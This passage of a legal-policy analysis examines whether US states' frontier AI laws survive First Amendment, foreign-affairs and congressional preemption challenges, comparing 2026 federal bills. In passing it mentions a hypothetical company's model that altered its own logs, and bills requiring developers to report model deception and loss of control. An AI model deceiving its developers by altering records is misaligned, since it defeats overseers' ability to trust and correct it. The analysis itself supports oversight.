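SB 53's ban on false statements raises a separate issue because it restricts speech. States can punish misleading advertising, but the First Amendment can protect other false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on lying about military medals. An executive's false remark in an interview would be harder to punish than a false claim in a sales document. The law's good-faith exception helps the state in both cases.

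The whistleblower protections are the least vulnerable to legal challenge because they mainly govern how a company treats its employees, and where they affect speech, they protect it.

New York and Illinois would defend their laws in the Second and Seventh Circuits, which do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. New York may have the easier task. In *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), the Second Circuit used *Zauderer* to uphold a rule requiring calorie counts on menus, although the restaurants had not deceived anyone. The Seventh Circuit was stricter in *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006). It struck down an Illinois law that required stickers on "sexually explicit" video games, on the ground that the label expressed an opinion. A company that disagreed with its auditor could likewise object to publishing criticism of itself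 under Illinois's audit rule, although a finding that it skipped a promised test is much closer to a fact than a judgment about whether a game is too explicit.

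## March 2026: the White House claim that AI development is a federal matter

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the proposals for Congress that President Trump's December order had called for. Its seven parts cover subjects from child safety to copyright, and the last asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". These are recommendations, so they did not change any state's law. The framework also calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that matters for foreign policy and national security, and gives this as the reason to keep states from regulating it.

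### What the states would lose and keep

The White House proposed that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development, "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalize a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct involving its model.

States would keep the power to enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers and users, including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They could still use zoning to decide where data centers go, and could set rules for their own use of AI in areas such as policing and schools.

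The first limit, the ban on development rules, would remove most or all of the three frontier laws. The limit on rules about use covers only "undue" burdens, but the ban applies however small the burden is. Read literally, it would override even a law that only required a developer to publish a contact address.

The limit on developers' liability for third parties' conduct is hard to reconcile with the powers the states would keep. A hospital that sued a developer for negligence after a ransomware attack would be relying on a generally applicable law, but a judgment for the hospital might also penalize the developer for the criminal's conduct. The White House did not explain which principle would prevail.

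The White House proposed little to replace the state frontier laws. Under its proposal, Congress would make sure that national-security agencies understood what frontier models could do and had plans to deal with any dangers, partly by consulting developers. But the White House opposed creating a federal rulemaking body for AI, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. It did not propose requiring developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents.

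### How interstate is AI development?

The market for frontier models is certainly national. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that a foundation model costs a great deal to build but relatively little to serve to each new customer, and that customers everywhere buy much the same product.

The same is true of many goods that states regulate, including medicines and cars. The description also fits some of the duties in the frontier laws poorly. For example, if a San Francisco company fires a San Francisco engineer for reporting that it skipped a promised safety test, both parties to the dispute are in California.

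AI development also has security implications, since a foreign government might steal a model's weights or a terrorist might use the model to make a weapon, but states have never left security entirely to the federal government. Deeks and Eichensehr (2025), in *Federalism and the New National Security*, describe state bans on police use of Chinese-made drones, and note that states often know the weaknesses of their own utilities and election systems better than federal officials do. The Constitution lets a state wage war without Congress's consent if it is invaded or in imminent danger. A rule that excluded states from every subject with security implications would prevent them from doing much of their ordinary work.

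### Three separate claims

The White House's reasoning can support three different claims: that Congress may regulate AI development, that Congress should regulate it in place of the states, and that current law already bars the states from regulating it.

The first is almost certainly right, because Congress has power over interstate commerce. But as Fu and Phillips-Robins explain, Congress can't simply forbid states to legislate, and has to regulate private actors. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), when it struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting.

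The limit may be easy to satisfy. In *Murphy*, the Court approved of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred state rules on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". It reasoned that the law in effect gave airlines a right to operate free of such rules. Congress could probably give AI developers a similar right without imposing any federal safety duties on them. LawAI cites the airline law as evidence that Congress can preempt state rules in order to deregulate.

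People sometimes use arguments that Congress may override state AI laws as if they proved that the Constitution already forbids those laws. An opinion piece in Governing, a magazine about state and local government, argued that the security and economic effects of AI development place it "squarely in the domain of the federal government". This supports Congress's authority to pass the 2025 moratorium, which the piece was defending, but it does not show that states lacked the power to regulate development before Congress acted. The White House asked Congress to act because, it wrote, states "should not be permitted" to regulate development. That request would be odd if the Constitution already prohibited them from doing so.

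Frazier did make the third claim in House testimony, arguing that federal inaction on a national issue cannot invite or permit state action. An article in the National Law Review calls the absence of a federal AI act "a deliberate pause". But Congress hasn't enacted that pause into law, and the votes against the moratorium suggest that many members wanted the states to keep legislating. Without a federal statute, the states are excluded only if the Constitution excludes them. Apart from the dormant Commerce Clause, the best constitutional argument for excluding them is foreign-affairs preemption, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that intrude on the federal government's conduct of foreign relations.

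### Oregon's judgments on communist governments

The broadest version of the doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968). An Oregon resident died in 1962 without a will, leaving heirs in East Germany. Under Oregon law, the state would take the property unless the heirs' country gave Americans equal inheritance rights, let Americans receive money from estates there, and allowed its own citizens to keep their inheritances "without confiscation".

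To apply these conditions, Oregon's courts had begun to judge foreign governments. They discounted statements by Czechoslovak officials because Czechoslovakia's government was communist, but accepted a certificate from the Polish ambassador after considering the US government's current attitude toward Poland. Bulgarian heirs lost because payments to Americans depended on the "whim" of Bulgaria's national bank, and Bulgaria complained to the State Department. The Supreme Court struck down the Oregon law as applied, finding that it had more than an "incidental or indirect effect" abroad, even though the Justice Department had told the Court that the law did not unduly interfere with foreign relations.

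*Zschernig* helps opponents of the frontier laws in one respect, because they would not need to identify a conflicting federal policy. But SB 53 requires companies to describe their own tests and safeguards, and applies the same definitions to American and foreign developers. It does not require a California official to judge any foreign government. A state law would come much closer to *Zschernig* if it banned models from countries that state officials considered hostile, or required a judge to decide whether the Chinese government secretly controlled a developer.

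The precedent is also weak. Deeks and Eichensehr call it the Supreme Court's only statement of this form of preemption, and doubt that courts should ever use this form of preemption against laws based on a state's traditional police power. To strike down SB 53 on this ground, a court would have to extend the precedent to a law about domestic safety.

### California's earlier disclosure law

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is a better precedent for the administration because it concerned a California disclosure law and a voluntary federal policy. In 1999, California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The purpose was to help Holocaust survivors and their families find unpaid claims. An insurer that refused would lose its license.

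The federal government took a gentler approach. In 2000, President Clinton signed an agreement with Germany that created a compensation fund of 10 billion marks and sent insurance claims to an international commission, which European insurers joined voluntarily. A senior Treasury official warned California that its law could wreck the agreement. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. According to the opinion on FindLaw, California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves", and the Court refused to consider which method would work better.

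The administration could describe its AI policy in similar terms. In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. If the federal government prefers voluntary cooperation with developers, a state that fines them for withholding information may seem to interfere with that approach.

But the policy in *Garamendi* was part of agreements with foreign governments, and it dealt with wartime claims, which presidents had a long history of settling. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the Court later said that its cases on such agreements involved "a narrow set of circumstances". Trump's June order sets up a domestic program, and a developer can take part in it and still send California a report.

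The Court also thought California had a weak interest in European insurance policies that were more than 50 years old. It contrasted California's law with a "blue sky" law, a general state law against securities fraud. In a footnote that Deeks and Eichensehr discuss, the Court suggested that when a state acts within its traditional responsibilities, a challenger might need to show a clearer or more serious conflict. Protecting residents from mass casualties is much closer to a state's traditional responsibilities than settling claims from the Second World War.

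Even the agreements in *Garamendi* were not enough for the four dissenters. Justice Ginsburg pointed out that the agreements never mentioned public disclosure and argued that a president who wanted to override a disclosure law had to address the subject clearly.

### The federal policy that would create a conflict

To defeat a state disclosure duty under *Garamendi*, the administration would need a specific foreign policy that the disclosure would obstruct. The framework's "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance" is too general for a court to tell which facts a developer must keep from a state.

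A better candidate would be an agreement with Britain to test new models together and keep the results secret. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical large developer, took part and found that its model gave dangerous help with pathogens. SB 53 would normally require Larkfield to publish a summary of the finding when it released the model. Doing so could breach the agreement, but SB 53 already lets Larkfield redact the summary to protect national security or comply with federal law.

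A secret incident would be harder to handle, because an agreement that barred Larkfield from telling anyone outside the two national governments would conflict with the 72-hour report that New York's act requires. Even so, a court could excuse Larkfield from that one report and leave the rest of the act in force. Deeks and Eichensehr recommend this kind of narrow ruling because putting all of "national security" off limits to states would prevent useful state laws as well as harmful ones. The judges might also doubt, after *Medellín*, that a president could make such an agreement override state law without Congress.

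Deeks and Eichensehr suggest several questions for judges in security cases, and the answers favor SB 53. Preventing deaths is a traditional state responsibility, and the law's duties serve that purpose. The law does not single out particular countries, and it requires developers to explain how they use national and international standards, which reduces the risk of a conflict with federal policy. But they also warn that judges tend to defer to the executive on security, especially during rivalry with a country such as China. A detailed government brief about a specific harm could therefore have real influence on a judge.

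### The parallel dispute over climate laws

New York and Vermont passed "climate superfund" laws to make energy producers help pay for the damage from greenhouse gas emissions, and the Justice Department sued both states in 2025. The United States then withdrew from the main international climate treaty. New York argued that the withdrawal left no foreign policy on emissions for its law to obstruct. The Justice Department replied that its case had grown stronger (Clark 2026, *DOJ*), and the administration called emission rules "contrary to the national and foreign policy interests of the United States". The administration could make the same argument about AI by presenting the decision not to regulate developers as itself a foreign policy.

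In 2026 a federal trial court held that the Clean Air Act preempted New York's climate law for domestic emissions, according to Hodgson Russ' *Federal Court Holds New York Climate Change Superfund Act Preempted*. The Clean Air Act does not cover emissions abroad, so the court relied on foreign affairs grounds to protect foreign producers from the New York law.

The ruling is less useful against the frontier laws than it first appears, because Congress has passed no equivalent of the Clean Air Act for AI. Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026) explains that the court also held that preemption came from the system Congress had created, so it did not matter that the Environmental Protection Agency had withdrawn its finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous. By that reasoning, a change in the administration's view of AI risk could not take the place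 of a statute. The foreign-affairs part of the ruling might help a Chinese developer that New York fined over training in China, but it would be of little help to a company in Texas.

The law may still change. Sidley notes that the Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether federal law bars a similar climate suit by Boulder County, Colorado. In April 2026, the Court let a soldier sue a military contractor in state court in *Hencely v. Fluor*. According to E&E News' *Enviros say Supreme Court decision boosts states’ ‘climate superfunds’*, New York and environmental groups argue that this decision weakens the administration's case against the climate laws. If state law can apply to a contractor working for the military, a security interest alone does not exclude it.

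### Reasons to prefer a national rule

None of this shows that state regulation is good policy. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal regulation is stronger for model development than for any other area of AI, partly because of federal expertise. The federal government already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for national-security risks, and it can attract specialists more easily than fifty state agencies could.

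The federal government also has classified information. Testers checking whether a model reveals a dangerous step in building a nuclear weapon may need to know which steps are secret, and a state official or private auditor will often lack the clearance. The Illinois auditor can check whether a company carried out a promised weapons test, but may be unable to judge whether it was the right test. This is a good argument for federal testing but a weaker one against state disclosure laws, which don't require state officials to test models.

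Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argues that a large state such as California could in effect regulate the whole country. Congress has acted on that concern before. A 2014 Vermont law required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced state labeling rules with a weaker federal standard.

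Fu and Phillips-Robins draw three conditions from that episode: the state's rule must be unusual, seriously flawed, and likely to become a national standard. SB 53 arguably meets the third, since a developer will probably publish one framework for the whole country. It does not clearly meet the other two, since New York and Illinois have copied it and safety advocates most often criticize it for requiring too little.

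The argument about China depends on how much the state laws slow American companies. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* warns of a "confusing, contradictory, and costly" patchwork, but the three frontier laws do not contradict one another, and the White House gave no estimate of their cost. Publishing a framework takes far fewer resources than training a frontier model. The laws may help the United States compete with China, because they press large developers to protect unreleased models from theft. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, quoted in AlterNet's *Trump targets 'wrong villain'*, wrote that most of the state laws "do not threaten our national security" and that "AI development" was the wrong category to preempt.

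Economic theory provides a less familiar reason for a national rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite the principle that the most local government that can account for a policy's full effects should set it. A catastrophe caused by AI could hurt people in every state, but California's legislators answer only to Californians. They might burden other states, or they might regulate too little because most of the people they would protect live elsewhere. The principle is therefore a reason to prefer federal safety duties to state ones, but not a reason to have no safety duties at all.

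### Reasons to let the states act

States and cities can often move faster than the federal government, as California did with SB 53. Deeks and Eichensehr cite Grand Forks, North Dakota, as another example. A Chinese company planned a plant near an Air Force base there, and the federal committee that reviews foreign investment found that it had no jurisdiction. The city stopped the project after the Air Force called it a significant security threat. Federal officials later expanded the committee's rules to cover sites like this one.

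Federal policy on AI risk has also changed quickly. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, then changed its approach after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April. Only weeks earlier, the White House had asked Congress to end state regulation of AI development. If Congress had agreed at once, it would have removed the only American laws regulating AI development just before the administration began to take the danger more seriously.

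The argument that states are useful laboratories is less convincing here. An essay in Lawfare, a site on national security law, argues that a state shouldn't impose its experiment on people elsewhere. The same few developers will also follow all three laws at once, so researchers will have no good comparison group. Researchers can still learn from a new kind of duty, such as Illinois's audits. If those audits find broken promises that journalists and employees missed, Congress will know more about whether to require audits nationally.

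Location helps California's case more than Illinois's because several leading developers are based in California, so many of the employees who might report a problem work under its laws. But the state also depends on these companies for jobs and tax revenue, which gives its politicians a reason to be lenient.

### How Congress has divided other industries

Congress has dealt with national products in several ways. Most of the examples below come from Fu and Phillips-Robins; the insurance example comes from a law discussed in *Garamendi*.

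| Subject | Who sets the rules | The states' role |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor safety | The federal government, which also keeps inspectors at each commercial plant | Economic decisions, such as whether to allow new plants |
| Airline fares and routes | Mostly the airlines, since deregulation in 1978 | Almost none |
| Nutrition labels | The federal government | Enforcing the federal rules |
| Car emissions | The federal government, with waivers for California | California can set stricter rules |
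| Insurance | Mostly the states | Broad control unless Congress legislates specifically about insurance |

The insurance market is national even though states set its rules, but insurers must deal with many regulators. If the federal government takes full responsibility for a dangerous technology, it may have to build a great deal, as it did for nuclear power.

The White House's plan for AI development most resembles airline deregulation, because it would bar state rules without adding comparable federal ones. The comparison is weak on safety, because Congress kept federal regulation of airline safety when it deregulated fares and routes. Passengers who dislike an airline's fares can also choose another airline, but the victims of a disease engineered with AI may never have been the developer's customers.

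Nutrition labels are a better model for disclosure duties. Food companies faced more and more state labeling bills and asked for a single rule. Congress wrote a strict national rule and let the states enforce it. A similar AI law could require one framework and one incident report, and state attorneys general could enforce those requirements alongside a federal agency.

The car-emissions model would leave states more room to try new rules. California regulated emissions first, and companies accepted a national standard once other states began to consider their own. California could still seek a federal waiver to set stricter rules. Hung (2026) also proposes federal minimum standards and waivers for AI. For frontier models, a waiver might let Illinois keep its audit requirement while other states relied on the federal disclosures.

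Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress usually replaces the state rules it removes, and that the best time for it to act is after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are entrenched. In March 2026, state frontier laws had barely begun to conflict. Only California and New York had them, and New York was about to bring its law close to California's.

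## 2026: bills in Congress that would take development rules from the states

An executive order cannot override the state frontier laws, so President Trump needed Congress to do it. During 2026, members of both parties drafted several legislative proposals on frontier AI. Some would override state rules on AI development, while others would add federal rules and leave the state rules in place. None had become law by early December.

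### The limit on Congress

Congress can preempt the state laws by statute, but under *Murphy v. NCAA*, the sports-betting case, a preemption clause is valid only if it is best read as regulating private actors, not as giving orders to state legislatures.

The Supreme Court looked at what a clause does rather than at its grammar. The airline deregulation law reads like an order to the states but is valid because it gives airlines a right. The betting clause neither gave private companies a right nor restricted them.

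A law that simply told states not to pass AI laws would therefore be risky. A law that puts federal duties on developers and frees them from state duties on the same subject should be safe, because it would make the state laws unenforceable without forcing any legislature to repeal them. The Court also held, in *Printz v. United States* (1997), that Congress can't compel state officials to carry out a federal program, which helps explain why the House bills described below let state attorneys general opt in to enforcement.

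### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the vote against the 2025 moratorium, wrote the broadest proposal. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes federal duties that go well beyond those in the three state laws. The Department of Energy would run a program to evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control, and developers would have to comply with it before deploying a system. Chatbot developers would owe their users reasonable care. The federal government, state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn.

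The bill's full name includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", but its table of contents lists no general ban on state AI laws. It lists three sections on state law, two of which are in the titles on children's online safety and product liability. In the text that Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office published, the third provides that nothing in the act "shall preempt any generally applicable law", including the common law.

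That last section would not protect SB 53, which is written for AI, but it would not override SB 53 either. A developer could take part in the Energy Department's program and still publish a framework in California, which leaves little basis for finding a conflict. Developers challenging SB 53 would have to argue that the new program occupied the whole field, as federal licensing does for reactor safety. Blackburn's text still has blanks for its bill number and committee.

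### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 4

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party supported it, including Scott Peters, who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024.

Most of the federal duties come from the state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and frontier developers would publish a report with each new model. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, within California's deadlines of 15 days or, in emergencies, 24 hours. The 15-day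 deadline is longer than the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found several other differences. Even the basic duties would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Developers would have to report the theft of model weights even if no one was hurt, which would close one of the larger gaps in the state laws. But the draft did not list a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident, so Larkfield, the hypothetical company whose model altered its logs, might have had nothing to report.

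The largest addition was a system of "independent verification organizations", private auditors that the federal center would license. Each large developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and every six months after that. Illinois auditors will check only whether a company kept its promises, but the federally licensed auditors would also judge whether those promises were good enough. SB 53 leaves that judgment to the companies.

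Federal fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. For most continuing violations, that looks larger than the fines under state law. A company that left its framework unpublished for 30 days could owe $30 million, while California's maximum is $1 million unless a court counted the lapse as several violations. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests the federal penalty may nonetheless be less strict, because the state laws don't clearly cap the penalty for one continuing violation at $1 million a day.

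In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce any existing or future law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The sponsors' summary and several news reports use "targeting" instead, which sounds narrower, since a law can regulate development without aiming at it. The draft exempted generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes the last exemption, which covers "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model.

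The bar on state laws would have ended after three years. States could presumably then have resumed enforcing their old laws, since preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. The summary gives no end date for the developers' federal duties.

### Five state rules under the June wording

The draft would preempt SB 53's framework duty because it governs how a company tests a model, guards unreleased weights and decides whether its own staff may use the model, all of which can happen before deployment. A document from Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. California could try to keep its requirement for a report at a model's release by arguing that publishing the report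 is an activity "upon" deployment. That argument fits the wording of the exemption but not the sponsors' stated intent.

It is unclear whether the draft would override **SB 53's whistleblower rule**. The rule regulates employment by banning companies from punishing whistleblowers, and a court might not count that as regulating model development. But Trahan's office listed whistleblower protection among the standards that belong at the federal level, and the draft contained its own version. The federal version would protect contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and would award double back pay. However, it would cover only reports that a company had violated federal AI law, while SB 53 also protects a safety employee who reports a grave danger when the company has broken no rule. That employee would lose SB 53's protection if the draft overrode the state rule.

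The draft would probably preempt **California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013**. Trahan's office said it would, along with part of a state law on watermarking AI content. That is not certain, because the duty to publish arises only when a developer makes a system available to Californians. The draft had no equivalent requirement to replace AB 2013, and only ordered a federal standards agency to run a pilot project on a template for documenting models.

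Whether a state could still impose **a child-safety duty on chatbot makers** would depend on how it wrote the duty. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to defend than one requiring changes to how they train, test or design a model before release. A state could probably still require a chatbot to give crisis information to a suicidal teenager, if it left the method to the company. It probably couldn't require the company to train the model on approved conversations or run a set of tests before release. Insurance Journal (2026) also understood the draft to bar state laws that require testing before a model reaches the public. If a duty looked like a rule on the service but a company could meet it only by retraining the model, a judge would have to decide which of those facts mattered more.

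**A negligence suit** would survive, because the draft exempted both generally applicable laws and common-law remedies. The hospital shut down by ransomware could still sue the model's developer but not its auditor, since the draft made verification organizations immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. The developer's one remaining argument would be that liability conflicts with the federal law. In *Geier v. American Honda*, the airbag case, the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving common-law claims does not prevent ordinary conflict preemption. A developer whose safeguards a licensed auditor had approved could therefore argue that a jury should not be allowed to find it careless. It would have to show that Congress meant the audit to settle the matter, and the exemption for common-law remedies suggests that Congress did not.

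### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, dropping the June draft's titles on the workforce, research and other subjects. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the new bill, says the draft had drawn substantial criticism over preemption. The bill went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

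The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes three tiers of developers. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish release reports and report incidents. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Large developers would also need a framework and an annual compliance audit. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed verification organization.

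Because the federal test counts spending, it covers some companies earlier than California's revenue test does. Larkfield, which needed no framework in California when it began training, would already count as large under the federal test if it had spent $1 billion on AI. An investor-funded laboratory with only $20 million in revenue would avoid the heavier duties under both laws, however much it spent.

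The bill corrected some of the June draft's omissions. Companies would again have to report deception by a model, and they would still have to report the theft of model weights and loss of control even if no one was injured. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with a framework that required almost nothing of it.

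The verification organizations would apply a looser standard than the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" suggests. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines it as mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a model carries a 1 percent chance of a $2 trillion disaster:

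0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion

On the simplest reading, it would pass if its expected benefits were worth $30 billion, even if the people who benefited were not the ones exposed to the disaster.

The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state has. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the company could challenge either in an expedited hearing. Violations could cost $10 million a day. Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous systems shut down, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

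The bill's preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas the bill regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The exceptions cover generally applicable laws, rules on deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and a state's own purchases and use of AI. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the clause's targets, although "new" could mean only obligations adopted after the federal law. The summary gives no end date for the preemption.

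| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's framework duty | Falls | Falls |
| SB 53's whistleblower rule | Unclear | Probably survives |
| Training-data disclosure law | Probably falls | Probably survives |
| Child-safety duty on chatbot makers | Depends on whether it dictates training or testing | Survives |
| Negligence suit | Survives | Survives |

AB 2013 is more likely to survive under the second bill because the training data summary it requires has little to do with catastrophic risk. Whistleblowing is not on the list of preempted subjects, and the summary of the bill describes no federal whistleblower rule that would replace the state one.

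The bill's narrower clause could remove the states' light disclosure rules while leaving some room for much stricter laws. The clause covers transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A state law like the vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, does not fit neatly under any of these. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders, and might well win, but the question is unsettled.

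Two details of the bill would favor developers. The federal framework duty would start no earlier than a year after enactment, so if preemption began at once, companies could go a year without an enforceable framework duty, state or federal. The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the disclosure duties to capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, such as most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

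### A federal floor

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) outlined the SAFE AI Act, a bill that would leave the state laws in place. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

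Under a federal floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline even if the federal one were longer. Companies would then have one more regulator to report to, although the federal-equivalence provisions in the state laws could remove some duplication. The sponsors had published only the outline, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text.

### Where the parties to the dispute stand

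Insurance Journal reported that technology companies praised the June draft and consumer groups criticized it. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from some industry groups, as well as from labor and civil society groups.

In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the draft, warned of falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The three frontier laws use nearly the same text, so that description doesn't fit them.

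Safety groups mostly liked the federal duties more than the preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor of state law into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect at least as much as the state laws it preempts. By that measure the draft does fairly well on frontier safety, because it provides for licensed auditors to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and no state does. It does worse on training data, where it would remove a state rule without replacing it. Carson's point about the ceiling has force even with a three-year limit, because state law can change a lot in that time. Less than two years passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the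 signing of the Illinois act.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The commission's opposition matters more now because Democrats will control the House.

Governors of both parties have resisted preemption. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the 2025 moratorium. Governor Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the Illinois act a month after Obernolte and Trahan had proposed to override it. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) cites a bipartisan letter from 36 state attorneys general in its discussion of the draft, but that letter dates from November 2025 and opposed a much broader ban. It is weaker evidence of their views on the 2026 bills, which would let attorneys general receive companies' reports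 and enforce the federal duties.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed much stronger rules than any state law contains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed his September call for a slowdown. If Congress passed rules this strong, states would lose much less by giving up their disclosure laws, since none of those laws can stop a training run.

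David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In June, the White House was already skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would give the administration much of the ban on state development rules it requested in March, but the new Commerce official's role would be close to that of the federal rulemaking body the administration opposed.

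### After the midterms

In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on AI's gravest risks before the elections. Democrats then won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and Democrats will chair the committees that consider it.

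The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Transformer, a publication on AI policy, found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026). However, campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while those favoring safety rules did well. Transformer concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

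Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the threat of a veto as a reason for Congress to settle on light rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need Republican votes. The veto lets Trump stop a bill that puts heavy duties on developers, but it doesn't help the administration get what it asked for in March, because he can't make a Democratic Congress override the state laws. A bill that overrode them without adding serious federal duties now has little chance.

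A deal would therefore have to look like the FRONTIER Act, with federal duties strong enough for Democrats and enough preemption for the White House. The SAFE AI Act contains no preemption, which makes it easier to pass in the House than to get signed. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. If Democrats and the White House don't agree, the states keep their laws. New York's act and most of the Illinois act take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.

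## 2026: how California's law worked in its first year

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state frontier laws that has been in operation for a year, because the main duties in New York and Illinois begin in 2027 or later. During 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and the law turned out not to require a report when OpenAI's models reached another company's systems. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of its new models were too small to meet the law's definition of a frontier model.

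### What developers published

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53's main duties began, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, according to TensorFeed, a website about the AI industry. Both companies also kept their older safety policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. TensorFeed describes these as voluntary documents that a company can revise whenever it wants.

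A separate legal document makes a company's binding promises easier to find. It also lets the company keep its more ambitious promises in a policy it considers voluntary and put only cautious ones in the document it could be fined for violating. The attorney general might still be able to enforce the older policies by arguing that any published plan for managing catastrophic risk is a frontier AI framework, whatever its title. The ban on misleading statements also applies wherever a developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk.

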